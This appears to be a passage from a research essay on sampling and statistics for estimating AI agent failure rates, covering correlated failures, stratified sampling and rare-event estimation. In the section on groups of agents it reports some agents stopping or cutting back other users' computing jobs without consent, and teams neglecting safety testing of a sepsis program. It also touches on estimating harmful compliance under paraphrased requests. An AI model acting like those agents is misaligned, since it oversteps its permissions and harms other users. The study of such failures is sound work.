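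Usage shares therefore affect the spread of outcomes as well as the average. Suppose the 1,000 agents are divided among A, B and C in the original shares, and each model independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that stops all its agents. The mean number of stopped agents is again 10, but the standard deviation is about 67, not much better than with a single model. An equal split would reduce it only to 57. A flaw in C stops 600 agents, compared with 100 for a flaw in A. An evaluator worried about mass failures should therefore examine the most widely used model most closely, even if it is neither the most capable nor the most likely to fail.

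### Research on algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists have studied shared failures mainly in hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry was that one unexpected shock could make them all fail together, as one disease can destroy a crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

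In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm often gets its own first choice, because its evaluator ranked the candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly natural conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other does, but both make worse hires on average than if neither had used it. Testing the algorithm at one firm would show the gain in accuracy but not this loss.

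Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure of how much systems fail the same people. They divide the observed rate at which all k systems fail someone by the rate to expect if the systems failed independently:

H = P(all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

An H of 1 means that joint failures are no more common than expected by chance. If two systems each fail 10% of people and both fail the same 5%, H is 5.

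In experiments on three datasets, systems that shared training data had more failures in common. Building systems on the same foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects, and the method of adapting it made a considerable difference. Knowing that agents share a model is therefore not enough to infer how correlated their failures are. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This is a good reason to suspect shared failures, but it is not a measure of them, especially since the harness can change a model's behaviour so much.

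*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measures how often commercial systems that classify images, speech and text fail on the same inputs. It compares three systems on each of eleven datasets. On one speech dataset, the systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If their failures were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings. All three actually failed on 12.9%, so H, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate, is about 4.9. Joint failures were more common than independence would predict on all eleven datasets.

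They also followed the systems over three years. Cases that both other systems got wrong made up 27% of a system's earlier errors, but only about 10% of the errors it corrected when it improved. In one year Amazon's system corrected 303 errors on a set of Chinese reviews, and at least one competitor had already been right in every case. Lower failure rates may therefore do little to help people whom every system fails.

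Some researchers think the danger is overstated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. They also note that bias may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

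The argument about fixed numbers works for hiring but not for most agent failures, because the number of failures isn't fixed. Every company could lose a database on the same day. The argument about finding and fixing problems applies better to agents. A developer that discovers a flaw in a popular model can correct it for all its customers at once, and money spent testing that model protects many people. But somebody has to find the flaw before it causes damage, and a correction won't reach people who run their own copies of an open-weight model.

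### How often different models fail together

Buying models from several developers does less to protect companies against mass failure if those models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

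Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern when seven models made trading decisions in 64 invented scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders across models. These were more strongly correlated in more capable pairs of models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging over such models, however many were used, would remove only about half of the variance. The statistical support for the link with capability is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models and so are not independent.

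These studies suggest that buying from several developers may give less protection at the frontier than one would hope. But estimates of correlation depend on what counts as independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models became slightly negatively correlated.

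The result also depended on which models Jo and colleagues included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared uncorrelated. With no other models for comparison, the method treated any question that every model got wrong as a hard question. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers. A benchmark with a narrow panel can therefore miss shared failures because its models are so similar.

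I think the raw overlap is better for estimating ecosystem risk. If 1,000 agents fail on the same day, it makes little difference to the victims whether the agents share a flaw or the situation was hard for any agent. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because switching half of the agents to another model would help with a flaw in the first model but not with a situation that defeats every model.

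Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find out which models are different enough to fail separately. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much a compression program could shorten each pair's answers together, since answers with shared patterns compress better. They then checked how often the same pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, about half as much but still above chance. They recommend comparing whole agent configurations in this way, though they tested only models without tools.

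Two models can also be nearly independent on one kind of task and highly correlated on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models correlated at 0.90 on average. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts on 568 questions, the errors of Claude and Gemini models correlated at 0.74. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. The two studies used different versions of the models, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a company that used Claude and Gemini to back each other up because of the first result might get much less protection than it expected.

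Most of this evidence comes from questions and forecasts, which differ from the work agents do. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) used tasks more like that work. In its 18,000 test missions, one agent handed work to another, and fixed rules determined whether each had broken its instructions. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which at least one failed. If the copies fail equally often, each fails on about 95% of the missions on which the other fails. A company that multiplied two failure rates of 10% would expect both copies to fail on 1% of missions, but the true figure would be about 9.5%.

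Some of the overlap may arise because the second agent works from the first agent's output. But using a different model for one of the agents reduced the overlap significantly, so the shared model must be part of the cause. The overlap did not fall significantly further when the different model came from another company. *ProbeAgent* (2026) similarly finds that closely related configurations, such as two versions of a model in the same harness, share more kinds of failure. In Huyut's simulated bank, the reviewer was a copy of the agent it checked and apparently made the same mistakes with dates.

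### Groups of agents

Agents can also cause harm together when each seems to act sensibly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, but did not all settle on one road.

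In another experiment, the agents' average behaviour barely changed while the outcome for the group changed a great deal. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide eight jobs' worth of requests between resources. In some groups, all nine agents had the same number in their instructions, and in others each had a different one. With OpenAI's Sol model, agents requested the resource labelled A 160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 times when they did not. But nine groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs and no group with a shared number did, a difference that an evaluator looking only at individual choices would have missed.

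Similar behaviour among AI traders can make a market more accurate when their information is good and less accurate when it is bad. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. Then the researchers gave every trader the same false commentary, claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its displayed value. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. A benchmark that gave the traders only accurate information would have found only the benefit of their similarity.

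Teams that share a goal can go wrong in a different way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the given patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured safety as the share of sepsis cases caught.

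Teams caught fewer cases than single agents with all five Claude models, but the gap ranged from 1 percentage point for Sonnet 4.6 to 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable model. It was 5 points for Opus 4.1 and about 35 for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A second task was to produce a news recommender that avoided misinformation but attracted many views. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its gap on one task would have predicted its gap on the other.

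Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they noticed fewer dangerous errors, and they were less likely to fix those they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the behaviours had information on how safe each finished program was, although it had to support every label with a quotation from the records. The link was much weaker in the recommender task.

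The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety. Having the agents review each other's work usually did not help. A team's failure rate therefore depends on how its owners organise it, just as a single agent's failure rate depends on its harness and permissions.

Agents that work for different people may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios in which several users' requests competed for something scarce. Each scenario compared one agent serving every user with a group of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The table gives the results for two Claude models. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value, and the last is the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking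 the patient who lost the slot.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients booking at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, with shared food orders and travel bookings, a single agent serving all users honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it before ordering. When the researchers reran failed orders, Opus 5 honoured 73% of the requests if agents had to read their messages before paying, and 46% without that requirement.

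Some behaviour can't be observed by testing one agent alone. When researchers shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 never did. As the groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

These results mostly measure performance rather than safety, and the single agent had an advantage because it received everyone's requests directly. In practice, people from different companies often could not share one agent. The separate agents at the clinic also did better than the single agent once they were given three extra instructions, succeeding for 95% of patients with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5.

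An estimate of ecosystem risk needs separate failure rates and usage shares for teams of agents, because the failure rates of single agents do not predict those of teams. The shares will be hard to find, since counts of tokens or requests don't show how many agents were working together. Even a small share of team runs could greatly change the estimate. Suppose model A's failure rate of 1 per 1,000 came from tests of agents working alone, but a quarter of A's runs take place in teams and fail 10 times per 1,000. Those team runs are 2.5% of all runs in the ecosystem. Counting them at the higher rate raises the overall failure rate only from 7.3 to 7.5 per 1,000 but doubles the harm, from 22 units to 44.5.

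## Designing a sample that answers several questions

One study can give separate failure rates for frontier models, popular models and deployed configurations, provided that every configuration has a known chance of selection and the evaluator publishes those chances. Survey statisticians build such studies from strata, which are non-overlapping groups that together make up the population. They sample each stratum at a rate that suits it, then use weights to combine the results.

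### Testing the frontier in full and sampling the rest

For agents, the first stratum could hold every frontier model in one standard configuration, for example its developer's own harness with the default permissions. There are few frontier models, so the evaluator can test them all this way, but each runs in far too many configurations to test every one. The second stratum would hold everything else, including other configurations of the frontier models, and the evaluator would sample from it. Unlike cut-off sampling, this design gives the smaller units some chance of selection.

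The evaluator draws configurations from the second stratum with probability proportional to use, so one with twice as many runs is twice as likely to be tested. Suppose the frame lists two frontier configurations and four others, called K, L, M and N.

| Configuration | Runs a year (millions) | Chance of selection | Failures per 1,000 runs | Unsafe runs a year (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
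| Frontier 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| K | 40 | 0.8 | 5 | 200 |
| L | 30 | 0.6 | 8 | 240 |
| M | 20 | 0.4 | 10 | 200 |
| N | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 200 |

The evaluator can test only two of the last four configurations, so their chances of selection add up to 2. The evaluator lays the four end to end along a line, each with a length equal to its chance of selection, then picks a random point in the first unit of the line and takes the configurations at that point and exactly one unit further on. This selects K and L 40% of the time, K and M 40%, and L and N 20%.

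To estimate the total number of unsafe runs, the evaluator divides each tested configuration's number by its chance of selection and adds up the results:

Ŷ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is the number of unsafe runs (the measured failure rate times the number of runs), πᵢ is the chance of selection, and the sum covers only the tested configurations. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator (1952). K counts 1.25 times and N counts five times, because N represents many small configurations that the draw usually misses.

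If the draw selects K and M, the estimate is 6 + 8 + 200/0.8 + 200/0.4, or 764 thousand. The estimate is 664 thousand for K and L, and 1,414 thousand for L and N. Weighted by how often each pair comes up, the three estimates average 854 thousand, the true total. The estimator is therefore unbiased, but any one estimate from only two draws can be far off, so a real study would need many more.

Dividing the three estimates by the 110 million runs gives failure rates of 6.0, 6.9 and 12.9 per 1,000. The true rate is 7.8. If the draw had selected K and M, an unweighted average of the four tested rates would be 4.5 per 1,000, because the frontier configurations would get half of the weight although they account for 9% of the runs.

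### Separate estimates for each group

The evaluator can use the same results to answer narrower questions. The frontier stratum has 14,000 unsafe runs in 10 million, or 1.4 per 1,000, and the choice of configurations adds no uncertainty because the evaluator tested both. With K and M, the estimate for the other stratum is 7.5 per 1,000. To estimate the rate for a group that cuts across the strata, such as open-weight models or agents that work without approval, the evaluator can divide the group's weighted unsafe runs by its weighted total runs.

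Small groups are a problem, since a sample of 200 configurations might include only five of a particular kind. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker adapt a method that statistical agencies use for small areas. A cheap predictor, such as an AI judge, scores every unit in the group, including those that nobody has graded properly. The evaluator averages these scores and corrects the average for the predictor's mistakes on the graded units. The last step moves the result towards the value that a regression on all the groups predicts:

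smoothed estimate = γ × (group's own estimate) + (1 − γ) × (predicted value)

with γ = σ²/(σ² + d), where d is the variance of the group's own estimate and σ² measures how much groups really differ from their predicted values. A noisy estimate moves a long way, and a precise one hardly moves.

Kawano and colleagues tested the method by estimating one model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded questions for each. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and 5.9 with the best version of smoothing. Pooling the groups without a predictor barely helped. Most of the gain came from knowing how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. Benchmark makers could often get this information from their own records.

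Smoothing can make a dangerous group of agents look safer than it is. When a group is small, bad results may reflect real danger or just bad luck, and the formula pulls the group's rate towards the prediction in both cases. Evaluators who publish smoothed rates should therefore publish the unsmoothed ones too.

### Dividing the runs between models

The evaluator also has to decide how many runs to give each stratum. Jerzy Neyman worked out the most precise division in 1934. If stratum h has a share W_h of the population, and single results within it have a standard deviation S_h, then out of n runs it should get

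n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ_j W_j S_j

Larger and more variable strata get more runs. In a stratum with failure rate p, the standard deviation S_h is √(p(1 − p)), which grows with p as long as failures are rare. To estimate harm instead of the failure rate, the evaluator multiplies each S_h by the harm per failure in that stratum.

Models A, B and C from the hypothetical ecosystem have 10%, 30% and 60% of all runs, and fail 1, 4 and 10 times per 1,000. With 10,000 runs to divide, the formula gives:

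| Model | W × S for failures | Runs, to estimate the failure rate | Harm per failure | Runs, to estimate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0032 | 390 | 100 | 6,720 |
| B | 0.0189 | 2,310 | 5 | 2,010 |
| C | 0.0597 | 7,300 | 1 | 1,270 |

Model A gets 4% of the runs in one case and 67% in the other, so the evaluator has to choose which quantity to estimate before dividing up the runs. Dividing them in a way that doesn't suit that quantity makes the estimate much less precise. The next table shows the standard error of each estimate under three ways of dividing the runs.

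| Division of the 10,000 runs | Error in failures per 1,000 runs (true value 7.3) | Error in harm per 1,000 runs (true value 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the failure rate | 0.82 | 16.2 |
| Best for harm | 1.73 | 4.7 |
| Equal thirds | 1.09 | 5.8 |

The division that is best for estimating the failure rate is nearly useless for estimating harm. In 390 runs, A has a 68% chance of never failing, in which case the estimate would omit A's 45% of the harm. Equal thirds work well for both, with an error about a third larger than the best possible for the failure rate and about a quarter larger for harm. An evaluator who wants both numbers, or doesn't yet know which one readers will need, could reasonably start with equal thirds.

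Neyman's formula also requires standard deviations, which are unknown before testing. A pilot study can estimate them, but a pilot of 100 runs would find no failures in A nine times out of ten. The formula would then give A no further runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that dividing runs based on a small pilot can be less efficient than dividing them equally. The method in *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead revises the division as results come in. A simpler precaution is to guarantee every stratum a minimum number of runs.

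The gains can also be modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), an approximate version of Neyman's division had about 84% of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, compared with about 91% for equal or proportional division. The strata in that paper differed from one another much less than models A and C differ in harm.

### Failures too rare to count

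A test that ends with no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 million takes about 30 million runs without a failure. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, and at that price the runs would cost over $2.5 billion. Yet an agent with that failure rate would do something unsafe about 100 times in a billion runs. Measuring a rare rate takes even more runs than ruling it out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to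 within a tenth of its value takes about 10 million runs.

Evaluators can avoid most of these runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. If a situation makes up a share p(s) of real runs and q(s) of test runs, they weight each of its results by p(s)/q(s). This method, called importance sampling, uses the same principle as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Suppose one run in 100,000 involves a certain dangerous situation and the agent fails in 1% of those, for an overall failure rate of one in 10 million. A test of 10,000 such situations would produce about 100 failures and measure the rate to within about 10%. Matching that precision with randomly chosen runs would take about a billion of them.

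That saving depends on two assumptions. The evaluator has to know how common the situation is, because if the estimate is off by a factor of three, so is the answer. The agent also has to be safe the rest of the time. If it might fail in ordinary situations too, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 million there still takes 30 million ordinary runs. And if nobody thought to include a dangerous situation, it can't be sampled, so weighting can't correct for its absence.

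Kim and colleagues used a model's failures to choose which questions to test next. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They started with a random selection and, after each of ten rounds, shifted the sampling towards the values that had caused failures, while leaving every version some chance of selection. In one problem, a single number accounted for 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. The method needed 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling to measure the model's failure rate on that problem equally well.

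The figure of 156 is the best case. It applies when the model answers each question 16 times and only the most common answer counts, which removes most random mistakes and leaves the systematic ones. With four answers per question, the saving on the same problem was only about 6%. On another problem, where the model failed more often and its failures were more spread out, there was no saving even with 16 answers. An agent usually gets one attempt at a task, so evaluators should expect savings closer to the low end unless the agent's failures are very concentrated.

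A model can also behave differently each time it gets the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Asked once, the model complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had complied at least once with 74%. To estimate such small probabilities, they altered the model's internal activity so that it complied more often, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original was to write it compared with the altered version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model.

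Each estimate applies only to one exact wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate rose to 19% for the worst of 25 paraphrases. A deployment-wide rate therefore depends heavily on how people phrase their requests.

The method also requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators don't have for closed models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, and agents would be harder because a run's importance weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Small mismatches multiply over a long run, so a few runs can end up with nearly all of the total weight. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of an altered one, and periodically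 move the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

Attackers and security testers often find rare failures much faster than any of these methods, by searching until something works. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. The probability that such a search selects any given case is unknown, so its results can't be weighted to estimate how often failures occur in real use.

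### Errors that more tasks do not reduce

The calculations so far treat every run as independent, but benchmark tasks often come in families. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this grouping with mathematics problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of a model's score between draws was 2.7 percentage points. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, it was 9.2 points. The usual formula for error margins, which ignores the templates, gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 51% of the time.

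With m tasks from each source, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. For the templates, ρ was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software faults, tasks from the same code repository had a typical correlation of only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories were worth only about 26 chosen at random.

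OpenAgentSafety's 356 tasks were developed from 80 handwritten ones, about 4.5 from each. They would give about as much precision as 100 unrelated tasks if the variants were as alike as Qiu's templates, or about 315 if they were as different as tasks in the SWE-bench repositories. The benchmark's existing results could be used to estimate the real figure. Qiu found that results from three earlier systems were enough to predict fairly well how much precision a typical new system would lose.

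Clustering can also exclude tasks. Only three of the 12 SWE-bench repositories have at least 40 tasks, so an evaluator who takes all 40 from one repository can never select tasks from the other nine.

Tasks are only one source of error. Messing's "total evaluation error" splits the variance of an average score into parts, each of which shrinks only with its own number. In simplified form,

variance ≈ σ²_task/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_judge/J + …

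for N tasks, V wordings of the prompt and J judges, with further terms for interactions and repeated runs. Adding tasks does nothing to the error from a single judge. On the AILuminate sample, where the judges differed so much, Messing projects that going from one judge and one wording to three of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats of everything would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

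For agents, the wording term includes the harness, which can add a lot of variation. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks, and the error margins published on its leaderboard cover only repeated runs of those same tasks. With these margins, the intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing added the variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

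A pilot with a few judges, wordings and harnesses would show an evaluator where the next thousand runs would be most useful. Messing acknowledges that the method can't detect whether the tasks cover the wrong situations. This coverage error doesn't show up in the variance of the results.

### When nobody can draw the sample

Outside researchers cannot currently draw a probability sample of private deployments, because they have no list of these deployments and no right to test them.

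This is less true of model developers and services like OpenRouter, because they see their customers' traffic. Anthropic has already drawn random samples of tool calls, and OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from randomly chosen conversations. These companies could sample configurations with known probabilities and publish the results with the sampling weights, without naming customers. Each company's sample would cover only its own traffic, so all would miss open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

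Everyone else has to work with volunteers and public data, and adjust the results. The standard adjustment, post-stratification, reweights the sample to match known facts about the population. For example, 80% of Model C's runs are supervised and fail 4 times per 1,000, while the other 20% fail 34 times per 1,000, so its true failure rate is 10 per 1,000. If 95% of the volunteers' runs are supervised, their raw failure rate is 5.5 per 1,000. Reweighting the two groups to 80% and 20% brings it back to 10.

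As in any poll, this works only if the volunteers resemble the rest of their group. If the volunteers' unsupervised agents failed less often than the others, at 20 times per 1,000, the raw rate would be 4.8 and the adjusted rate 7.2, which is closer to 10 but still well below it. We can't tell from the volunteers' results whether this has happened.

Even a mild preference in which systems get tested can badly distort the results. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 model responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. Users gave an average of 81.7 to the responses they chose and 54.1 to the rest. The researchers drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear, much as complaints might draw a reviewer's attention to bad responses. The correlation between a response's rating and its selection was only about 0.03.

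A formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives the resulting error as

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is that correlation, f the fraction of the population sampled and σ the standard deviation of the ratings. With 5% of the responses sampled, the error is about 0.13 standard deviations. That is the typical error of a random sample of about 60 responses, and the biased sample had about 3,400. An AI judge that scored every response would not have solved the problem, because the graded responses used to correct the judge were themselves a biased selection.

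Adjusting to the wrong population can also make an estimate worse. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed AI assistant users and weighted them to match AI users instead of all adults. Matching all adults would have given too much weight to the kinds of people who seldom use AI. Weighting volunteered agents by each model's share of all traffic would be a similar mistake, since much of that traffic is chat and roleplay.

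Model-based adjustment can therefore correct imbalances only in features that the evaluator has measured in both the sample and the population, such as the model, the harness or whether a human approves the agent's actions. A small random sample, even from a single cooperative provider, would show how far the adjusted estimates from volunteers are from the truth, at least for that provider's customers.

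### What a benchmark report should state

Half a page is enough to describe a benchmark's population. The entries below are for an imaginary study of coding agents.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population and period | All runs by coding agents in October 2026 |
| Unit | One model in one harness, with its tools, permissions, instructions and oversight |
| Frame and known gaps | Configurations in two providers' traffic; no self-hosted models, which may make 20% of runs |
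| Selection | All 8 frontier models in their developers' harnesses; 60 of 2,400 other configurations, with probability proportional to runs |
| Weights | One divided by the chance of selection, using the providers' run counts for October |
| Tasks | 300 tasks from 150 separate incidents, with severe ones oversampled and reweighted |
| Missing results | 5 configurations would not start; rates given with their runs counted as all safe and as all unsafe |
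| Estimands | Share of runs with an unsafe action, for frontier configurations, for the others and for both together |

The same table works for a benchmark that tested seven models chosen for convenience. Its population is those seven models in one harness, its selection method is the researchers' choice, and its average describes only those seven.
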